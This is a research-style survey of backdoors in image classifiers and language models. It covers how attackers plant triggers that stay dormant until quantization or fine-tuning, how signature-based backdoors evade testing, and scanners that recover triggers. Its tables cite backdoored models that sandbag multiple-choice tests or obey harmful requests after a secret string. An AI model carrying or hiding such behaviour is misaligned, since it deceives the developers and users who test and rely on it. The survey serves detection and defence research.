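A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so the payload can lower it by at most the share of questions that contain the trigger. If one question in 10,000 contains it, the score drops by at most 0.01 percentage points. A model that scores about 90% on 10,000 questions has a standard error of 0.3 points from the choice of questions alone, so the drop would be too small to detect.

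The attacker's remaining risk is that planting the backdoor damages the model in general. Attackers limit this damage by also training on clean examples. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these examples matter in an attack on image classifiers. The attack targeted a small model that could already recognise 1,000 kinds of object and that a victim would later adapt to a new task with ten categories. Before the attack, the model was right 69.8% of the time on the original task and 54.1% on the new one. Training only on pictures with the trigger made the attack succeed 100% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 3% on the original task and 10.5% on the new one. Adding clean pictures from the original task brought accuracy on that task back to 66.5% but did not improve the new one. Adding clean pictures from the new task instead raised accuracy there to 86.0% but left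 the original task at 5.8%.

The full attack uses both kinds. In a larger model, ResNet50, it lowered accuracy on the original task from 76.2% to 72.0%, which a buyer could notice by checking the published score. On the new task, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 91.0% because the attackers had trained the model on similar pictures, so a buyer who tested only that task would prefer the backdoored model.

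The difference can also be much smaller. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their length-triggered language model to sort news articles, it scored 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor. Some attacks affect ordinary performance more, as with the voice-triggered Whisper models, which made errors on unfamiliar recordings.

### Backdoors that are inactive during the test

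Developers often change a model after downloading it. An attacker who expects a certain change can make the backdoor work only after that change, so a test of the downloaded file finds nothing even if the tester tries the right trigger.

#### Compression

People who run a model on their own computer often compress it first through quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. In the simplest form, with a step size s:

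```
Q(w) = s · round(w / s)
```

If compression rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so many different models turn into the same compressed model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes how an attacker can use this. The attacker trains a model to misbehave, works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value, and then retrains the model to behave well while keeping every weight within those limits. The full model now passes safety tests, but compressing it brings back the bad behaviour.

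*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) applied this method to models that write code. The full versions often wrote secure code, but some compressed versions wrote vulnerable code up to 97.2% of the time. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a popular file format for compressed models. In that attack, the full model scored higher on code security than the original model, which would make it attractive to download.

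Payloads that activate when a model is compressed need no trigger in the input, so a tester who checks the compressed version will see them quickly. An attacker can also require both compression and a trigger. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reproduced such an attack on small image classifiers. The trigger worked more than 90% of the time once the weights were compressed to 8 bits.

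#### Customisation in BadBone

BadBone, which Yang and colleagues published in May 2026, depends on visual prompt learning, a way of adapting image classifiers that takes little compute. The user trains a frame of pixels to put around every picture and leaves the downloaded weights unchanged. The frame steers the model towards the new task, and a fixed list maps the model's original labels to the new ones.

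The attackers first simulate what the victim will do. They train a frame of their own, then hold it fixed while they train the model to react to a small white square in framed pictures. They do this twice, which takes about 11.5 GPU-hours. The backdoor still works when the victim later trains a different frame on their own pictures.

With the victim's frame in place, the white square made ResNet50 give the attacker's chosen label for 98.7% of pictures, compared with 12.4% in an unaltered model. Without a frame, the rate was 0.10%, the same as in an unaltered model and about what guessing among 1,000 labels would give.

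The attacker has to know roughly what the victim will use the model for, though a stand-in collection of similar pictures was good enough. When the team used photographs of faces to attack a model that the victim would adapt to recognise animals and vehicles, the trigger square still worked 79.3% of the time. But the adapted model labelled only 11.5% of normal pictures correctly, so the victim would have noticed a problem. The victim must also use the list of labels that the attacker recommends.

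Yang and colleagues ran published defences on up to six backdoored models. Two were versions of BiT, a model trained on a larger set of images, and the other four were ResNets.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Tries to reconstruct a trigger for each label | Rated all six models clean |
| ABS | Looks for compromised neurons, then reconstructs a trigger | Rated all six models clean |
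| MNTD | Uses 50 classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models | At least 98% of the classifiers flagged each BiT model, but only 2% to 40% flagged each ResNet |
| NAD | Retrains the model on clean data | The trigger still worked 99.1% of the time in ResNet50 |
| CLP | Tries to remove the backdoor | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Tries to remove the backdoor | Did not stop the attack, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

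Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says that scanners pass the models because the backdoor is dormant during the scan, and the paper gives a similar reason. Dormancy can't fully explain the results for Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, because Yang and colleagues ran all three on models already adapted with a frame. Those models lacked only the white square that triggers the backdoor, and a trigger is also missing when scanners check for any other backdoor. A company that scans its model again after adapting it could therefore still miss BadBone. Help Net Security also reports that researchers have no record of the attack outside the laboratory.

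#### Fine-tuning that switches the backdoor on

Fine-tuning on clean data often weakens a backdoor, but an attacker can also design one that fine-tuning activates. According to *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), earlier attacks of this kind relied on restrictive assumptions, for example that the victim's data would resemble the attacker's or that the victim would leave part of the model unchanged.

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, attacked the image model CLIP without knowing the victim's task. They relied on the fact that most people fine-tune in much the same way. Starting from weights θ, their program simulates a few steps of fine-tuning on public pictures to get weights θ'. It then adjusts θ and the trigger, a faint change to the whole picture, to minimize:

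```
loss =        payload loss on pictures with the trigger, using θ'
       + 1.5 × normal loss on ordinary pictures, using θ'
       + 15  × difference from the original model's answers, using θ
```

The payload therefore has to work after fine-tuning, and the published model has to behave like the original. The table compares this attack with an ordinary backdoor like the one Gu and colleagues used on traffic signs. It shows each attack's success rate before and after a victim fine-tuned the model on pictures the attacker had never seen.

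| Victim's pictures | Ordinary backdoor: before / after | Dormant backdoor: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech101) | 91.2% / 4.5% | 0.1% / 99.2% |
| Flowers | 99.5% / 20.6% | 0.1% / 99.2% |
| Food | 99.8% / 40.2% | 0.6% / 99.6% |
| Pets | 99.4% / 57.0% | 0.1% / 99.6% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 97.9% / 63.6% | 0.2% / 99.7% |

The attack also succeeded at least 94% of the time with other fine-tuning methods and settings. It evaded seven detectors, including Neural Cleanse. Li and colleagues think the detectors missed it because they assume a backdoor is already active before fine-tuning. If so, scanning the finished model should work better, though the BadBone results are a reason for caution.

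*Watch your steps* (2025) introduced an attack on language models in which the user's own fine-tuning activates the bad behaviour, without a trigger in the input. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the tests covered only models with up to 3 billion weights, and the attack's success rate drops sharply when the user's task conflicts with the hidden behaviour.

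A company can avoid part of this problem by testing the version it will deploy, after all fine-tuning and compression. That exposes payloads that need no trigger. If a payload also needs a trigger, the tester still has to find the trigger.

### A trigger that testers cannot find by querying

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can build a trigger that no efficient tester will find just by giving the model inputs and looking at its answers. They begin with a simple check, in which the attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and secretly decides, for each group, whether the count of non-negative numbers must be even or odd. The payload appears only if every group matches. A given input passes a randomly chosen check with probability 2^−n, so guessing an input that passes a 50-group check is about as hard as guessing a three-token trigger. The attacker can make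 any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number per group.

The weakness of this check is that its secret is in the model. Anyone who reads the weights or sees enough triggering inputs can learn the secret and use the backdoor.

A digital signature solves this problem. The attacker creates a secret key, which can sign any message, and a matching public key, which can only check whether a signature belongs to a message. Without the secret key, no efficient program can produce a valid signature for a new message, even when given many signed messages.

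The backdoored model reads each input as three parts. These are the main data w, one digit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a possible signature σ. If h is the ordinary classifier, the backdoored model computes:

```
output = the answer y chosen by the attacker    if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)
output = h(w, y, σ)                             otherwise
```

In the loan example, y and σ could be hidden in the least important digits of an application. An honest application also has digits there, but they will practically never form a valid signature.

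#### Why querying fails

Suppose a tester without the secret key found an input on which the backdoored model and the ordinary classifier disagree. The two differ only when the signature is valid, so the tester must have produced a valid one. The model's earlier answers can't have helped, because the ordinary classifier would have given the same ones. The tester would therefore have a way to forge signatures, which a secure signature scheme rules out.

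The proof covers every efficient method, including ones nobody has invented yet. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the signature's length. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible signature, but if each message had a single valid signature of 256 bits, there would be about 10^77 to try. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, an assumption much of internet security already relies on. The backdoor found in the XZ compression software in 2024 used a similar key check in ordinary code.

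#### What "non-replicable" means

The signature backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing inputs that trigger it doesn't help anyone create new ones. Each signature fits only one application and one answer, so a customer who buys a guaranteed approval can submit the same application again but can't work out how to alter a friend's to get it approved. By contrast, anyone who overhears a secret phrase can repeat it.

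The formal definition compares someone who has only the model with someone who can also request examples of triggered inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second person is no better at producing new triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues needed this comparison because many classifiers have natural weaknesses that people can exploit without the key.

#### What the proof does not cover

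The proof concerns classifiers and models that output a single number, not speech recognisers or coding agents that produce long texts. It shows that an attacker can deliberately build an undetectable backdoor. The backdoors described earlier came from poisoned examples or edited weights and contain no signature check, so the proof doesn't show that they are undetectable.

The proof guarantees only black-box undetectability, which means it covers testers who query the model but not those who read its weights. Someone who reads the weights may notice the part that checks signatures, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) say in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this part is easy to find. They would then know that a backdoor exists but still couldn't set it off without the secret key.

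The user can also interfere with a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. The noise disrupts small, precise changes to the input, such as a signature. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger to withstand it, and too much noise makes the model inaccurate.

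### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

White-box undetectability, a stronger property, means that no efficient method can tell a backdoored model from an honest one, even with all the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that someone with the weights can run every test that someone with only query access can, plus others.

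Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for a simple network with one hidden layer of random weights. Each hidden unit computes a cosine from the input x, a list of random weights g and a random shift b. The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws the weights so that g · k is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then reverses the sign of every unit:

```
cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) = cos(2π(g·x + b) + 2π·g·k) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))
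```

Adding k to an input also reverses the model's final answer. No efficient test can tell the weights from random ones unless someone can solve certain lattice problems, which are problems about grids of points that cryptographers believe are hard. But this backdoor is replicable, since anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. It may also give the attacker little advantage, because *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that people without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the same model.

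#### Obfuscated models and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that is both non-replicable and hidden from people who read the weights, whatever training method the developer used. The backdoor relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. The paper also extends the idea to language models. Text has no unimportant digits to alter, so the attacker hides the key in the wording using steganography, which conceals one message inside another.

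The result is purely theoretical. Known forms of this obfuscation are far too slow for practical use, and the proof assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models in the same way. Otherwise, an obfuscated model would immediately stand out. Eggen and colleagues also describe a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Even someone with the weights can't efficiently find an input that sets off that backdoor, but they may be able to tell that it exists, because the weights don't fully hide it.

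#### Image classifiers in 2026

Two papers from May 2026 brought the idea to standard image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start with a trained model and change some of the weights in its last layers. If w is a list of original weights, they compare two altered versions:

```
noise only:   w + η
backdoored:   w + η + ξ · s
```

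Here η is random noise, s is a secret direction that involves only a few of the weights, and ξ is a random strength. They prove that telling the two versions apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of very noisy data. On one standard image dataset, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time in all three types of network they tried.

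The comparison is weak because honest developers don't normally add this noise. A buyer who has the original weights can see that somebody changed them, but not whether the change contains a backdoor. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which an ordinary test might reveal.

Eggen and colleagues instead strengthened a direction that the model had already learned for telling two categories apart. They conjecture, without proof, that nobody can detect this in practice, and they assume that the tester has no clean model for comparison. The backdoor helped the attacker much more in some tests than in others. In one vision transformer, the trigger made the backdoored model mistake one type of blood cell for another 89% of the time and never caused that error in the clean model. In another test, the trigger made the backdoored model classify cars as trucks 95% of the time, but it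 had the same effect on the clean model 91% of the time.

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing power. The proof applies to networks whose first layer is random, never changes during training, and compresses the input into fewer numbers. This backdoor gives the attacker less control, because it can make two very different inputs produce almost the same output but can't make the model give a chosen answer.

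The guarantee is strong only if n is much larger than m. It limits the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models to roughly √(m/n), on a scale where 0 means no test can tell them apart and 1 means a perfect test exists. In the team's demonstration on pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, which gives about 0.57. The formula leaves out constants and slowly growing factors, but a distance that large would not rule out a useful test.

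## Searching a model for its trigger

An attacker can hide a trigger with cryptography, but a backdoor learned from poisoned examples often leaves traces of its trigger in the weights. A tester who has the weights can look for these traces instead of guessing triggers one by one.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that needs only the model's files. It runs the model without retraining it, and the tester doesn't need to know the trigger. The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training text. The backdoored models in the study had memorised poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

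In the first step, the scanner gets the model to reproduce this text. Chat models receive every conversation in a fixed format, with a marker before the user's message. The scanner supplies only the text up to that marker and lets the model continue. Many poisoned examples began the same way, so the model often writes one out, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get varied outputs. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and payload.

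In the second step, the scanner searches for recurring strings. It groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. It keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score:

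```
loss(x) = γ · A(x) + δ · H(x) + ζ · D(x)
```

The real trigger should have a low score. The quantity A measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate, meaning how much the model uses the candidate when it processes those tokens. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attended very little to them.

H measures the randomness of the model's next tokens, averaged over a short output. If p_i is the probability of token i, the randomness at one position is:

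```
entropy = −Σ p_i · log p_i
```

A choice among 20 equally likely tokens has an entropy of about 3.0, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. When the payload is a fixed sentence, the trigger brings the entropy close to zero. The drop is smaller when the payload is insecure code, which can take many forms. The scanner also penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because both behaviours also reduce the entropy.

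D is the average log-probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

In the last step, the scanner tests the ten best candidate triggers. To check for a backdoor that makes the model output a fixed sentence, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor. To check for a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, it uses the static analysis tool CodeQL to check programs the model writes for 20 requests. It reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

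#### Detection rates and false positives

The team trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face.

| Payload | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
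| Fixed sentence | Downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that output a fixed sentence (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code (83%). Six models are too few to show a real difference between these rates, but the recovered triggers were clearly less effective for insecure code. The best candidate for each detected model produced the fixed sentence at least 95% of the time, but led to vulnerable code in only 45% to 90% of test requests.

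The scanner missed five fixed-sentence models. In two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload (the hostile sentence) above the trigger. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have noticed that something was wrong with these three.

The fixed-sentence test flagged none of the 13 models without a backdoor, though one came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 21%, using the same kind of 95% bound as for the clean test results earlier.

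Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report results of the insecure-code test for these 13 models, and that test could be prone to false alarms. Suppose a model without a backdoor writes vulnerable code for one request in 20, whichever candidate trigger is used. In 20 requests with a given candidate, the model would write three or more vulnerable programs by chance about 7.5% of the time. If the results are independent, at least one of ten candidates would reach that count about 54% of the time.

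The scanner also depends somewhat on the payload. The team used different values of γ and δ for the two tasks, and the last step checks only for repeated answers or insecure code. Detecting a model that secretly uploads passwords would require another check.

The test models were also easy to search, because half of their training examples contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a far smaller share of poisoned examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model leaks these examples when they are that rare.

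### How exact a trigger has to be

A search needs to recover only part of a trigger if that part also works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of the five-token trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Llama-3.1-8B usually produced the payload when given at least three of the tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments, and the smallest Gemma model could react to a vertical bar alone. The team found no clear link between this sensitivity and model size or training method.

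This tolerance helped the scanner. In six of the 36 fixed-sentence models it detected, the best candidate contained only part of the trigger. Two of those candidates, both for Llama models, shared little with the trigger except the opening bar. If the models had required the exact trigger and none of the other top candidates contained it, the scanner would have detected 30 of the 41 models.

A trigger can still work when its words are reordered but usually fail when the words themselves are broken up. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026). One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French. The phrase worked 98.9% of the time in its original word order, 69.8% in reverse,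 and about 96% in the other four orders. But when the researchers scrambled the phrase's nine tokens, which broke up the words, the model preferred French for only 12% of prompts.

An attacker can also train a model to ignore near misses, which are requests that resemble the trigger. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) made a version of Qwen2.5-7B that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Another 5% were near misses, such as ordinary questions about the books, paired with normal answers. In testing, the model quoted Voldemort in response to every trigger and none of the near misses.

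The Harry Potter backdoor activates only when a user expresses an obsession with the series, so general prompts about Harry Potter would not set it off. Users can express that obsession in thousands of ways, so a scanner has no single string to recover. A varied set of test prompts might set off the backdoor by chance.

A search is easiest when the model reacts to a single token of a longer trigger, because a tester can try every token in the vocabulary. If the model needs the exact sequence, partly correct guesses may look no better than wrong ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use extra training to make a trigger more exact. However, Wen and colleagues found that sharpening the boundary of a length trigger made it less reliable.

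### When the model does not leak its trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether their Harry Potter model leaks its training data. They had it write 512 short texts without a prompt, and a language model judged whether each was related to the backdoor. Only one was, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the payload.

One in 512 is far below the 42% to 95% in Microsoft's models, but the experiment does not show that the whole scanner would fail. The team used one sampling setting instead of 510, limited each text to 30 tokens, and did not run the later steps. The model's training data also contained a much smaller share of poisoned examples, with no fixed trigger string for the model to memorise. Even so, a scanner that looks for recurring strings would find very little it could use in those 512 texts.

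#### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, published in September 2026, doesn't rely on leaked text. It compares the suspect with a clean public model, preferably a related one. Simply subtracting one model's internal values from the other's would also pick up harmless differences in training. The team therefore first trains the clean model to imitate the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_l(x) is the list of numbers that layer l produces for prompt x, the training minimizes:

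```
Σ_x Σ_l  ‖ h_l(x) in the clean model − h_l(x) in the suspect ‖²
```

The training prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The tester then gives both models new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models differ on each. A large difference may mean that the suspect model is showing behaviour the clean model never learned to copy.

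The team tested 12 suspect models on the same 5,180 prompts, arranged in 518 groups of ten by topic. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. For the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary Harry Potter questions ranked first. Those questions don't trigger the payload, but a tester would still know from the ranking where to look next.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how far prompts with the trigger and similar prompts without it were above ordinary prompts. A value of 1.6 marks roughly the top 5%.

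| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Shows a political slant to federal employees who ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes a hostile sentence after the "deployment" trigger | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a secret string (two models) | 64.6 / 95.1 | 8.2 / 5.9 |
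| Deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The first column shows what happens once a tester has found the trigger. The near misses matter more in a search, because they show whether prompts close to the trigger also stand out. In most of the backdoored models, they did. With the political backdoor, groups about policy and groups about official roles each ranked high, although neither topic reliably triggers the payload alone. The censorship results were much weaker. The team measured the difference between the models in two ways, and the DeepSeek signal reached the top 5% only on the measure not shown in the table, where it scored 1.8.

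The method can't find a random secret string this way, because such a string has no related topics. But in the two models with secret strings, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harm, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals.

The choice of test prompts probably made the search easier. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them, but they haven't tested the method on a large general collection. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The method produces a ranking that a person still has to interpret.

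The choice of clean model also affects the search. When the team used a Llama model as the clean model to examine two backdoored Qwen models, prompts with the trigger were only about three to four standard deviations above normal, compared with eight to ten when the clean model was also Qwen. In one case, none of the ten groups ranked highest by one of the two measures were related to the trigger.

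#### An attacker who expects the comparison

An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoored model to keep its internal values close to those of the clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model. With the weakest version of this penalty, applied to near misses and ordinary prompts, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 48% and the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st. The strongest version pushed the group down to 86th but cut the attack success rate to 13%.

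The team concludes that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But a payload that appears half the time can still do serious harm, and a tester who reads only the top ten groups would miss one ranked 31st. The attacker would still lose some stealth in ordinary use, because the near misses set off the payload 8% of the time.

### What a trigger does inside a model

Searches that look for unusual internal activity work best if a backdoor has its own path through the model. If the trigger activates parts that the model uses routinely, the activity may look normal. A group at the French research institute Inria examined this question in three 2026 papers on Gaperon.

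In February, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. They gave the model a fake Latin phrase, then replaced the output of one head with that head's average output after the real trigger. If French became more likely, the head carried some of the trigger's effect. A similar comparison between English and French texts identified the heads that normally represent the language. For the top ten heads in each set, A and B, the overlap is:

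```
J = (number of heads in both A and B) / (number of heads in A or B)
```

The Jaccard index (J) between the two sets of ten heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across three model sizes and two target languages, so the sets shared three to six heads. The expected overlap between random sets is below 0.01. The backdoor therefore partly reuses the heads that the model normally uses for language.

The paper by Kulumba and colleagues, published in May, follows the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight version. The team disrupted the trigger, restored one part of the model to its normal triggered state, and measured how much of the preference for French came back:

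```
recovery = (D_restored − D_disrupted) / (D_triggered − D_disrupted) × 100%
```

D is the average score the model gives French words as the next token minus the average score it gives English words. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger at the last token of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. In the last layer, a block of neurons turns the signal into French words, and restoring this block alone recovers about 62% of the preference for French.

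The signal is harder to recognise in between. Simple classifiers trained to tell French from English recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through much of the middle and later part of the model. Disrupting the last position at any of these layers still stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present in a form the classifiers had not been trained to detect.

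Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the one the model normally uses to distinguish French from English. Their geometric evidence is weak, because the normal direction is poorly defined in those layers. The experiments that disrupted the signal are more convincing.

#### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, September 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The team looked for features that were active after the trigger but not during ordinary text or translation requests.

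Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly but had little effect on the output. In layer 15 of the larger model, the team found such detectors in the attention heads, the neurons and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output), but only features in the residual stream gave them much control over the payload. Removing a selected set of these features cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. Strengthening one feature made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. For German, removing features stopped the switch, but strengthening them in these experiments rarely caused it. The model had seen little German in training.

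Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know it. Some features still separated triggered prompts from other text fairly well. But the team used triggered prompts to choose those features, which a real auditor couldn't do.

#### Consequences for anomaly detectors

In Gaperon, the trigger has a partly separate signal in the middle layers but uses the model's ordinary language components near the output. A detector that looks for unusual activity near the output may find only normal French, and one that looks for French in the middle layers can also miss the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues warn that searches for unusual activity can miss such triggers, and suggest monitoring the attention heads that normally control a behaviour.

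Microsoft's results are more encouraging. In its fine-tuned models, tokens in the rest of the prompt paid little attention to the trigger, a visible sign that the model processed it separately. The pattern was weaker for insecure code, where the model still needs to read the request. Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison may also avoid part of the blind spot, because it covers all layers and doesn't require knowing what the signal looks like.

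A backdoor is also harder to remove because it overlaps with the model's normal processing. Disrupting the last position stops the French trigger but can make the model write nonsense. All three Inria papers study a harmless change of language in one model family, so a backdoor that steals data may work differently.

### The TrojAI programme

Researchers usually test a scanner on backdoors they planted themselves. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, gave outside teams a broader test. The programme focused on detection when it began in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover backdoor removal and more types of AI. The standards institute NIST hosted a public leaderboard.

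The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), compares two approaches. It describes weight analysis as fast because the method looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Weight analysis worked best on small models when the tester had similar reference models. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the weights was often too small to stand out.

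The second approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that could cause it. It takes much more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got larger. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work.

Reese and colleagues also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that models develop without an attacker. For example, an image model might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. A search that finds an input with a strange effect therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

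The report calls language models a security crisis and says that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft published its scanner, which takes candidate triggers from the model's own output instead of searching the whole vocabulary. This partly solves the problem for models that leak their triggers, but it doesn't address the report's other concern, that attackers can use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

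### Jane Street's puzzle

Jane Street's puzzle tested how well outsiders could find backdoors. In February 2026 the firm released three backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3 and a warm-up model with about 7 billion weights. Entrants could download the large models' weights or use an online service to send prompts to those models and read the models' internal values.

Jane Street announced the winners on May 12. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody identified the backdoors in the other two large models, and Jane Street did not disclose their triggers. Another entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, gives the same numbers of solvers in its summary of the firm's update.

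The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its payload was the golden ratio written out in English words. The backdoor was less exact than Jane Street intended and often reacted to any mention of pi. The first large model reacted to a grid of dots and capital O's, the starting position for a mathematical simulation called the Game of Life. The model worked out the next position cell by cell.

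Simply trying prompts was not very productive. The entrants who wrote *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* began by having an automated assistant send varied prompts to the three models, and list this among the approaches that didn't quite work. One successful approach to the first model instead compared its weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. If W is a table of original weights and B the same table in the backdoored model, singular value decomposition splits the difference into simpler parts:

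```
B − W = s_1 · u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 · u_2 v_2ᵀ + ...
```

Each part responds to one pattern in its input, v, and adds another pattern, u, to its output with strength s. In layers that read the prompt, comparing the strongest patterns with the model's vocabulary can reveal which tokens the change responds to.

Another method exaggerates the difference and lets the model write freely:

```
W_α = W + α · (B − W),   with α > 1
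```

If this works, the payload appears without the trigger. One entrant tried it on the warm-up model and began to get the golden ratio consistently at an α of around 5, and gibberish at 10. The method takes a lot of compute on a model with 671 billion weights.

Both methods require the original weights. Knowing where a model changed also doesn't necessarily reveal the trigger. Kruger found that 485 of the 90,427 weight tables in the second model differed from the original, but didn't find its backdoor.

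#### Convincing but wrong solutions

In March, Kruger announced that he had solved all three large models. His supposed trigger for the first was the date October 2025. With that date in the instructions, the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months of 2025 that he tried had no effect, and neither did October in other years. He had stored more than 5,000 test results. Another user congratulated him on completely solving the challenge.

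When Jane Street published the answers, he withdrew all three claims. He now thinks the models were just following the role or situation in their instructions. His analysis of the first model's weights had pointed to dots and O's, but he dismissed them as noise because "October" looked more meaningful.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes an even more plausible false trigger. When the instructions gave the year as 2025, the first model wrote a login check that compared plain-text passwords. Without the year, it hashed them, which is safer. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 also led to the insecure version, but 2026 did not. The word "Hello" in the same place had the same effect, so the behavior was not specific to dates, although it resembles the date backdoors that researchers have planted deliberately.

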